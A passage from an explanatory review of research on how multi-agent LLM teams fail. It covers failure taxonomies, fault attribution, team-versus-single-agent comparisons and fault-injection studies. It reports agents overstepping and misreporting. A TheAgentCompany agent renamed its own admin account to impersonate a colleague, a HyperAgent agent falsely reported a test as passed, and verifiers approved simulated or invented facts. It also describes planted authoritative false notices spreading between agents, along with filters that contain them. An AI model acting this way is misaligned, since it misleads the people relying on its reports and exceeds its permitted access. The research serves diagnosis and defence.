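Replacing CodeLlama with Qwen removes about 63% of the labelled failures in either framework, while replacing ChatDev with MetaGPT removes 27% or 28%. This comparison makes the choice of model look more important than it would with two leading models, which would differ less, because CodeLlama is much smaller and weaker than Qwen. The totals also count a harmless repetition and a fatal mistake equally. Still, they don't fit the claim that organisation matters more than the model.

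The individual failure modes are more informative than the totals. When both frameworks used Qwen, ChatDev failed to recognise that it had finished the task in 94 runs, compared with 3 for MetaGPT. MetaGPT stopped too early in 47 runs, compared with 1 for ChatDev. Since the model was the same, these differences must come from how the frameworks organise their agents. Disobeying the task specification depended much more on the model. Within MetaGPT, it occurred in 94 runs with CodeLlama and 12 with Qwen. Designers can therefore do a lot to control when a team stops, but a team of weak models will probably keep disobeying clear instructions however it is organised.

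All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, applied the same taxonomy to newer models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Their agents worked alone, diagnosing faults in computer systems from saved logs and alerts. Repeated steps were again the most common failure, and mismatches between reasoning and action were also frequent. Cemri and colleagues count those mismatches as misalignment between agents, and they make up about two-fifths of that category. If they are also common when an agent works alone, the category overstates how many failures come from agents working together.

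A behavior labeled as a failure doesn't always cause the run to fail. Jha and colleagues found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini's failed runs, but also in 59% of its successful ones. Incorrect checking differed much more, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Part of this gap may come from the definition, since confirming a wrong diagnosis counts as incorrect checking. Cemri and colleagues made the same comparison on a small sample of ChatDev runs and found incorrect checking almost as often in successful runs (20%) as in failed ones (25%).

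### From the first error to the failure

Labeling a run by its visible failure also gives little guidance on what to repair. Wang and colleagues labeled 44 of their runs "incorrect verification" and found five origins for the failure. In 16 runs the verifier had accepted the result of a wrong decision, and in another 16 it had accepted an invented fact. The error began with a corrupted handoff in six runs, a misread observation in four and a defective brief in two. A verifier that looks up the source of every claim would catch many of the invented facts, but it could still approve a well-sourced answer to the wrong question.

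One example is a run by a single agent in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. The agent, running Amazon's Nova Pro model, had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code, copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of searching for Alex Turner, it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". The directory then listed two people with that name.

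The agent then guessed two web addresses and ran two web searches, none of which helped. It opened a chat with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote, "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". It answered each of the next 81 prompts to continue by saying it was waiting for Alex Turner. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

TheAgentCompany describes this pattern as a fabricated shortcut, which fits the renaming but doesn't explain the 81 turns of waiting. The agent waited because it had messaged the wrong person and believed Alex had received the message. The screen showed both the duplicate name and the real recipient, but the agent never checked either. A rule against changing the directory would have prevented the renaming, a check of the recipient would have caught the misdirected message, and a limit on identical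 turns would have ended the wait. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account name back.

For the main study, Wang and colleagues recorded the same sequence of events for 95 failed runs by teams. They defined the origin as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs where they could measure it, the median origin was 18% of the way through, or about step 6 in a run of 33 steps. For half of the errors, at least two-thirds of the run then passed before the failure became visible. Their definition of the origin favours early steps because it always selects the first fault in a chain.

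Wrong decisions made with adequate information were the most common origin of failure, at 42%. Invented information came next, at 26%. For example, an agent stated a fact it had never looked up, or gave a tool a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success. Misread or dropped observations accounted for 11%.

Handoffs caused fewer of the original errors, but they mattered in one type of team. In 59 of the runs, a manager agent assembled a group of specialists for each question. About a fifth of these runs went wrong at the start, mostly because the manager passed on a garbled task or a different one. The specialists may then have followed their instructions perfectly, but they never saw the user's question, so examining them alone would not explain why the team failed to follow the user's instructions.

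### Evidence that no agent used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence in its context and didn't act on it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

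In one trace from the MAST collection, this happened at a handoff. The framework HyperAgent was fixing a bug in Matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs. One agent wrote a test that opened an interactive window, which a person would have had to operate. The test's only output was an unrelated message about fonts. The agent still reported that the test had succeeded and that the problem "has been resolved", but ended its report by saying that the output was "just an example". The planning agent then declared the solution tested and ended the task.

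Cemri and colleagues label this run as disobeying a role and withholding information, but the planner received the final warning and ignored it. A harness could prevent this by accepting a claim of "tested" only with a record of the completed test.

Noticing a problem often didn't lead to fixing it. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs, and agents responded to some difficulty in 34, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but relied on the same false belief, so the team got stuck again in a slightly different way.

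These figures overstate how badly agents handle contrary evidence in general. The sample includes only failed runs, so it leaves out any run in which an agent noticed a mistake and fixed it. The study shows that failed runs often contain usable evidence, but the 88% figure is not the share of all evidence that agents ignore.

The annotation has its own weakness, because Wang and colleagues had a language model do it. They gave each trace to a separate instance of Claude with a written protocol, and they report checking only 11 of the results by hand. In the 88 runs just mentioned, earlier researchers had marked the step responsible for the failure. The step Claude marked as the origin was within one step of theirs in 59% of these runs. That is moderate support at best, since many of the runs have only about nine steps, and two random choices in a nine-step run would be that close about 31%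 of the time. Claude and the researchers were also labeling slightly different things.

The study suggests which repairs are worth trying. Restoring the agents' state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the brief or a rule about when to stop, so a restored team would have repeated it. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents left unused could have addressed the error in 74% of the runs, and a fixed statement of the task, agreed at the start, could have done so in 67%. These figures are judgements from reading the traces, and nobody has rerun the teams with the repairs in place.

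### Naming the agent and the step

A developer with a failed run usually wants to know which agent made the mistake and when. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can find out. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains the logs of 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 are short runs by automatically assembled teams, and the other 58 are longer runs by Magentic-One, a team of five agents that includes an orchestrator and a "web surfer". Most of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied come from Who&When.

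The benchmark defines responsibility by what would have happened if an agent had acted correctly. Z(τ) is 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action would change Z from 1 to 0, with the earlier steps held fixed and the later steps free to change in response. When a run has several decisive errors, the benchmark attributes the failure to the earliest.

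In the invoice example, the orchestrator's false statement about the time zone is a decisive error, because a correct brief would have led to a correct repair. The reviewer's approval is also a decisive error, because a test on a real order would have exposed the bug. The rule attributes the failure to the orchestrator because its error came first. A developer might still choose to improve the reviewer, which could then catch other mistakes as well.

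The three expert annotators found these judgements hard. They spent about 84 hours on the 184 logs and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. Often several agents had made mistakes in the same run, and the annotators had to decide which mistakes mattered. If a web search had failed, they sometimes had to visit the websites to see whether the information was there.

Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o in several ways. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going through the log one step at a time worked best for naming the step, but was only 14.2% accurate. Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer, and for runs of more than 90 steps the models almost never found the right step.

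Models have improved considerably since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Who&When. The table compares their results with GPT-4o's when it wasn't given the correct answer to the original question.

| Judge | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
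|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The newer models find the right step in about half of the short runs and more than a third of the long ones. Each long run counts for about 3.6 percentage points in their scores, so the differences among the three models come from a few runs. The models still find it much easier to name the agent responsible than the step. All the long runs come from the same five agents, and the web surfer made more of the decisive errors than any other agent.

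Zheng and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify the faulty step using smaller models. With a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. They conclude that the model has information about the error that doesn't appear in its answer. But they trained the probe on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so it may have partly learned where errors tend to occur. Wang and colleagues cite an audit of such benchmarks in which simple predictors matched GPT-4.1 by using superficial cues.

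Other researchers train small models for this job. *StepFinder* (2026) describes one that gives extra weight to early steps and beats prompted language models at finding the faulty step, especially in long runs. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 63.9% for the step, though on a different main test set. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gets its best results on Who&When by modelling how an error passes between agents. The last two studies also found the step harder to identify than the agent.

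Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs for error messages and found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) had crashed after the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Who&When's labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25, most often the web surfer. That agent may well have made a mistake earlier in the run, but a score that counts only agents and steps can't record a fault in the harness. The search didn't rely on Claude's annotations.

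For now, an automatic verdict is most useful for deciding where a person should start reading. When GPT-4o read the whole log of a long run, its answer was within five steps of the labelled step 43% of the time, which can save a lot of work in a log of 100 steps. A developer can then test the suspected step by correcting it and running the team again from there. The developer should also rerun the original version several times, since it might succeed on another attempt without any correction.

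## Google's comparison of one agent with four kinds of team

Finding out whether a single agent would have succeeded where a team failed requires running both on the same task. Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, did this with four kinds of team. On financial analysis, a team with a central orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

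In the study, teams failed slightly more often on average than a single agent did. People often quote it as evidence that teams multiply errors by 17, but that figure doesn't measure how often teams fail.

### The design and the results

The study compared a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A configuration is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues summarised 180 configurations across four benchmarks. They later added software repair and command-line tasks, each tested with eight models, which brought the total to 260 configurations.

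Teams typically had three workers. In the independent team, the aggregator joined the workers' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The centralised team added an orchestrator that directed the workers for up to five rounds, and the decentralised team held three rounds of debate. Every system had the same prompts and tools. Kim and colleagues report that the computing budget was also the same, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

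The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score, so the 80.8% gain is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task (benchmark) | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
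| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

### Why analysis gained and planning lost

The financial questions divide naturally into parts. In one trace, a single agent researching a merger searched the news, looked at some company filings and then worked through the other sources one by one without covering enough of them. In the centralised team, one worker researched news and regulation, another the filings and a third the effects on operations. None of them needed the others' results to start, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

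In PlanCraft, an agent makes objects in the game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three grid), moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. In the centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. But looking up the recipe takes a single step, and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's job was necessary, and the messages about the other two used up tokens.

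A fixed token budget makes this worse because teams take more turns. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average and centralised teams took 27.7, so a budget of 4,800 tokens leaves about 670 per turn for a single agent and 170 for a team. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that a team of ten would need about 157 turns, leaving about 30 tokens for each. Real teams usually get more tokens than a single agent, and Anthropic estimated three to ten times as many. The planning result is therefore a better guide to spending a fixed budget than to what a team with more tokens can do.

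It is also unclear how equal the computing budgets were. According to the paper's appendix, a single agent could use ten iterations, while the three workers in a centralised team could together use up to 45. The reported success per thousand tokens implies that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents, unless that figure counts tokens differently. If the teams did have more computing power, their planning results are even worse than they look, and some of the gain in finance may come from extra searches.

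### What the 17.2-fold figure measures

Kim and colleagues define error amplification in two ways. The task-level version compares how often the systems fail. If P is the share of tasks a system completes, its error rate is E = 1 − P, and the amplification is

A = E(team) / E(single agent).

For planning with independent agents, the ratio of the team's failure rate to the single agent's is (1 − 0.170)/(1 − 0.568), or about 1.9, so the team failed nearly twice as often. For finance with an orchestrator, the ratio is (1 − 0.631)/(1 − 0.349), or about 0.57, so the team failed 43% less often. The paper reports an average ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3.

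The trace-level version uses the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. It is 1.0 for a single agent, 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 17.2 for independent ones. These numbers can't be ratios of failed tasks, because single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average. Even a team that failed every task would have an average error rate only about 1.9 times as high (1/0.534).

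The 17.2 is hard to interpret even as an estimate of extra work. The paper describes the measure in words but gives no formula. Independent teams have the highest factor, even though their workers don't communicate and so have no coordination failures in the paper's error counts. The paper also gives each type of team one factor for all six benchmarks, so the 17.2 applies equally to financial analysis, where independent teams scored 57% higher than single agents.

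The study's counts of factual errors are more useful. Teams in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. This difference supports checking results before combining them, but the benefit is far smaller than you would expect from the gap between 17.2 and 4.4.

### The reported 45% ceiling

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents rarely helps once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, because a strong agent leaves a team fewer failures to fix, but the team still has to spend effort on coordination.

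The 45% figure comes from a regression, an equation fitted to the scores of all 260 configurations. In its standardised units, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's score. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which is a raw score of about 45% by the paper's conversion.

Both coefficients are uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data give only a very imprecise estimate of the crossing point. The −0.236 is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. The paper calls the ceiling its most robust finding, but the term that stays significant after this correction is the single agent's score on its own. That term mainly reflects that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as a single agent, which would be true without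 any ceiling.

The paper also tests the rule on software repair and command-line tasks. The rule correctly predicts whether the best team beats the single agent in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Each pairing used only 20 tasks, so the scores typically have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Comparing the single agent with the best of four such uncertain team scores also favours the teams. In all nine pairings where the single agent scored below 45%, at least one team did better, but in three of them the best team solved just one more task. Developers have to choose a team before seeing the results. Always choosing the centralised team would have beaten the single agent in five of the nine pairings, tied in two and lost in two.

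Still, the weakest models gained a lot from teams on software repair. GPT-5 nano solved 1 of 20 tasks alone and 7 with an orchestrator, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 14 to 10. This difference is not visible in the average loss of 2% to 15% on this benchmark. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

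### Tools and predictions

The study also reports a penalty for teams on tasks with many tools. Its explanation is that dividing the token budget leaves each agent too few tokens to work out which tools to use and how. But the six benchmarks offer only six different numbers of tools, from 2 to 16, so the regression can't separate the effect of tools from other differences between the tasks. The effect is also no longer statistically significant after the correction for shared benchmarks. The scores don't follow the pattern either. Decentralised teams gained 5.6% on WorkBench, which has 16 tools, while centralised teams lost 19.2% on Terminal-Bench, which has two.

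The sign of the coefficient is also a problem. The relevant term multiplies the number of tools by efficiency (success divided by the relative number of turns), and its coefficient is negative. Single agents are the most efficient arrangement, so this term on its own predicts that their performance falls relative to that of teams as the number of tools grows, which is the opposite of the reported penalty.

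The full equation explains about 37% of the variation in scores for configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler equation that uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the coordination measures add very little to predictions of the score. However, the full equation correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out.

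The equation did worse when Kim and colleagues tested new models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on web research. It predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, but a centralised or decentralised team won each time. The best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48% and Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 50%. The smaller gain for the model with the higher starting score fits the idea of a ceiling. All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

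### Tests by other researchers

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A language model played the customer. The single agent handled the whole conversation, while the team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that ran all the database commands and an adviser on company policy. Three-quarters of the single agent's conversations stayed within a certain number of tokens, and Yang and Shi set the team's limit at four times that number.

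Thirteen pairings of a model with a company passed basic checks of the software. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of them and about equally well in one. The single agent scored clearly below 45% in only two pairings, both in telecoms. The rule predicts that a team would help there, but the teams scored 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit, one team caught up with the single agent by using 5.5 times as many tokens, and the other still scored 10 points lower.

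The team had a serious flaw, though. Its orchestrator didn't have the descriptions of the database tools, so it often gave orders with the names of nonexistent tools or the wrong labels for inputs. The database agent carried out only about 25% of the orders to change data exactly as written. Giving the orchestrator the descriptions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with the improved team. Their results are therefore strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against teams in general.

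Yang and Shi also had a single agent follow the team's cycle of planning and reviewing, with the same token limit. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the telecoms tasks, this agent scored 36.0%, compared with 34.0% for the ordinary single agent and 12.0% for the team. The extra planning did no harm when one agent had all the information, so the team's lower score came from dividing the work or from hiding the tool descriptions from the agent that needed them.

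Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them split a job. The loss in Google's software-repair tests was much smaller.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also object that the team in such comparisons often gets to read more than the single agent, so a gain may come from the extra information rather than the organisation. They tested five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 forecasting questions, giving each the same tools and switching off web search. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between any two arrangements. The objection may apply to Google's financial tasks, where three workers could search more sources than one agent.

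*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives mathematically why teams on a fixed budget help under some conditions and collapse under others. It uses Kim and colleagues' results as its main evidence from real systems, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

### Sharing information without combining it

Teams can also fail when the work divides well, because the agents still have to combine the parts. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the data for 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 agents and let the agents decide what to share and with whom. In the simplest problems, such as finding the largest number in a collection, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other.

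The agents often chose a sensible way to communicate. When looking for the largest number, for example, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent without being told to. But the best of the three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded only 36.9% of the time on average. Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent, to separate the difficulty of the problems from the difficulty of cooperating. This table shows the success rates for GPT-OSS-120B. The amount of data grows with the number of agents.

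| Number of agents | Simplest problems, one agent with all the data | Simplest problems, team | Hardest problems, one agent with all the data | Hardest problems, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0.0% |

The single agent also does worse as the data grows, but it outperforms the team at every size. The team's disadvantage is largest on the problems that require agents to exchange the most information.

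Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather the information they need and then fail to combine it. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, goes further and argues that the problem is reasoning, so better message passing can't fix it. The failure counts only partly support Meiklejohn's argument. In 28.6% of the runs Liu and colleagues analysed, agents had all the data and still calculated wrongly, for example by answering 619 instead of 620. In 37.2%, which includes some of the same runs, an agent answered too early. One had heard from only 28 of 100 agents when it submitted 208 instead of the correct 114. A harness could prevent early answers by rejecting any submitted before every agent has reported.

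Training may help with the calculation errors. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) gives an example in which four agents count how often the word "delta" appears in their lists. Before training, one agent reported two occurrences when it had only one. The agents exchanged counts without showing their lists, and all four gave the wrong total of 18. After training, one agent again miscounted, reporting none when its list contained the word twice, but it also sent the list. Another agent recounted, and all four gave the correct total of 5. A developer can get some of the same protection without training by requiring each worker to return the data behind its result.

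## Planted errors and how far they spread

Comparing scores can show that a team did worse than a single agent, but not which mistake caused the difference. A failed run usually contains several mistakes, and the trace alone can't show whether the run would have succeeded without a particular one. Researchers therefore use fault injection, which means planting a known error at a known point and running the same task with and without it. Engineers have long used this method on computer networks and servers, where some faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

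In the invoice example, an experimenter could put the false statement about the time zone into the orchestrator's brief in twenty runs, leave it out of twenty others, and compare how many repairs in each set still produce the wrong date. The difference is the effect of that statement. The experiment doesn't show how often an orchestrator makes such a mistake on its own, so it can't predict a team's overall failure rate.

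### A model of how one error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe the spread of an error with a model like those used for epidemics. They represent the team as a graph, with an arrow from one agent to another if the first's output enters the second's context. Then they follow a single false claim. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or depends on it. Mentioning the claim only to reject it doesn't count. The main measure, S(t), is the share of agents that have adopted the claim at step t.

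The model has two probabilities. The first, β, is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after one exposure to a neighbour that holds it. The second, δ, is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round. If k neighbours hold the claim and each exposure acts independently, the chance of adopting it in one round is

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

With β at 0.3, one tainted neighbour gives a 30% chance of adoption, and three give 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The full rule also allows for agents that already hold the claim:

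sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))fᵢ(t).

Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim at round t, and fᵢ(t) is the probability that its neighbours pass the claim to it in that round. Suppose δ is 0.1 and all three neighbours keep repeating the claim. The probability that the agent holds it is 66% after one round and about 82% after two (0.9 × 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.66).

While few agents hold the claim, the model predicts that it will spread if

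βρ(A) > δ.

A is a table of which agents read which others, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the connections feed back into each other. ρ(A) is 2 for a hub exchanging messages with four workers, and 4 for five agents that all read each other. With β at 0.3, βρ(A) is 0.6 for the hub and its workers, so the claim grows unless δ, the probability that an agent drops it in a given round, is above 0.6. For the five agents that all read each other, βρ(A) is 1.2. Because δ can't exceed 1, the model predicts early growth in that team however readily agents drop the claim.

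The threshold doesn't work for a one-way chain. No message returns to an earlier agent, so the spectral radius is 0 and the formula predicts no growth for any β. Yet in a test with chains of five agents, the planted text reached 92% of them. An error needs feedback to keep growing, but it can reach the end of a short chain by passing from each agent to the next.

In that test, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword and counted the agents that repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials per topology. The model's curves came close to the observed ones. This is weak support for the model, because each fit adjusts two parameters to only four averaged points, and repeating a codeword is easier than relying on a false claim. Xie and colleagues treat the threshold as a rule of thumb, not a calibrated forecast.

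### One false notice in six frameworks

They then planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in six open-source frameworks. Each team had three or four agents, and the notice went into the first agent's instructions.

| Topology | Framework | Average share of agents that adopted the notice | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | LangChain | 89.2% | One agent after another |
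| Chain | MetaGPT | 100% | One agent after another |
| Star | LangGraph | 100% | A jump once the hub adopted it |
| Star | CrewAI | 100% | A jump once the hub adopted it |
| All-to-all | AutoGen | 100% | To nearly all agents within three steps |
| All-to-all | CAMEL | 100% | To nearly all agents within three steps |

Having a reviewer on the team didn't reliably stop the notice. These results are close to a worst case, though, because the notice had the authority of a system message. When the researchers sent a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final result in few or no runs in almost every setting. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step logic and calculation problems, where the claim reached the final result in 46.7% of runs.

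The wording of the message strongly affected how far the false claim spread. When the researchers made the message sound authoritative or urgent, the claim reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks, compared with 32% to 52% in CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star topology, so topology alone doesn't explain how vulnerable a team is. The way a framework routes and reuses messages also matters.

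Where the error starts also matters. In both star frameworks, an error planted in the hub reached every agent. When the error was planted in a worker, the infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct the longer they stay in the system. As evidence, they count the contaminated rounds before a correction, and the count rises from 1.0 for a correction at step 2 to 3.9 for one at step 6. That count would rise with delay in any case, so it shows that a late correction leaves more work to redo, but not that it is less likely to succeed.

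### A filter between the agents

To contain such errors, the researchers built a filter that splits each message into separate claims before delivery and compares them with claims the system has already confirmed. A claim that follows from the confirmed ones passes. If a claim contradicts them, the filter blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. The filter has three modes for claims that neither follow from the confirmed ones nor contradict them. The mode that uses the least computation passes these uncertain claims on with a warning label, the middle mode investigates those from central agents, and the strict mode investigates them all.

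Xie and colleagues tested the filter on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. They compared it with agents that review their own messages and with AGrail, an existing guard that checks each message as a whole.

| Protection | Final result free of the false claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per safe result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
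| Filter, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Filter, middle mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Filter, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

AGrail stopped many false claims but usually stopped the work as well. Removing a single claim lets the rest of the message through, which probably explains much of the filter's advantage.

According to the paper's summary, the filter prevents infection in at least 89% of runs. But 89% is the average for the cheapest mode, which prevented infection in only 58.3% of runs in one LangGraph setting. The filter also checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves, so it may do worse on claims that no reference covers.

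The filter needed to block false claims to be effective. When the researchers let it detect them but not quarantine them or send them back, only 3.1% of results were free of the planted claim, compared with 2.2% without any filter. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in failures that occurred naturally, where agents often noticed a problem and carried on.

### Agents with orders to trust each other

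A planted error can also target the checking. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 kinds of fault in three systems and ran each system with GPT-5 and with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. Their robustness score is the share of the tasks a system completes without the fault that it still completes when the fault is planted.

One of the systems, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables. One agent proposes an answer, a judge checks the reasoning, and if the judge finds a mistake, other agents revise the answer. For the fault called "blind trust", the researchers instructed the judge to trust the first agent's output without checking it, then planted errors in that output. The robustness score was 6.3% with GPT-5 and 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3.

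Jia and colleagues attribute this reversal to the GPT-5 judge obeying the order and letting the errors through, while the DeepSeek judge often checked anyway. The explanation is plausible, but they give little evidence for it. They report that the GPT-5 judge accepted the faulty reasoning in about 93.68% of failed cases. That number is exactly 100 minus the robustness score of 6.32, so it looks like the failure rate itself, not a separate count of what the judge did.

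The result doesn't mean that stronger models generally make teams more fragile. Under blind trust, both MetaGPT and the third system, Camel, scored 0%. GPT-5 did better than DeepSeek-V3 against planted false facts in MetaGPT (45% compared with 23%) and against unworkable plans (56% compared with 44%). A stronger model seems to be better at spotting wrong content but more likely to carry out a wrong order from its designer. The order here was in the system message, so the GPT-5 judge did roughly what it was trained to do. Writing "trust the analyst's output" to save time removes the verifier, and does so more completely when the model is more obedient.

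Other faults showed how a system's organisation can limit the damage. Table-Critic kept over 89% robustness against faulty plans because its agents could go back and revise, while MetaGPT, which works in a fixed sequence, kept about half. When the researchers removed important information from messages, MetaGPT kept over 90% because its agents could find the missing details in a shared pool of messages. Camel, which has no such pool, kept about 67%. MetaGPT also kept more than 93% when the researchers duplicated or misdirected messages, because ordinary code discarded the extra ones before any model read them. However, the systems did different tasks (writing code, reading tables and shopping online), which may explain some of these differences.

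### Messages that vanish or arrive incomplete

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, left the agents alone and damaged the messages between them. In more than 29,000 runs on 100 web, software and office tasks, they made messages disappear, miss a deadline, lose part of their content, carry altered facts or give way to an older message. They used three arrangements:

- In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
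- In the hierarchical team, one supervisor instructs one worker, then checks the evidence and decides.
- The flat team is the sequential team with a second route, which carries a copy of the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent.

With damaged messages, the flat team succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential team in 3.3% and the hierarchical team in 3.2%. Nearly all of the flat team's advantage comes from its second route. It succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than the sequential team when the worker's evidence message disappeared, but the difference was less than one point when a message disappeared before the two routes separated.

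The averages also depend on where the researchers planted the faults. Five of the six kinds of fault behind them damaged the evidence message, which was the message the flat team had a backup of. The 53% therefore shows the value of a second copy of one important message. It is weak evidence about teams in which every agent messages every other, though the word "flat" might suggest such a team. The grading was also strict, since a run could fail for missing evidence even if its answer was right.

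Zhou and colleagues compared the effect of changing the team's organisation with that of changing the model. Switching among three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and two from the Qwen family) rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat team rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. This is good evidence that organisation matters, but for a special kind of failure, in which even an excellent model would fail because the evidence it needs never reaches it.

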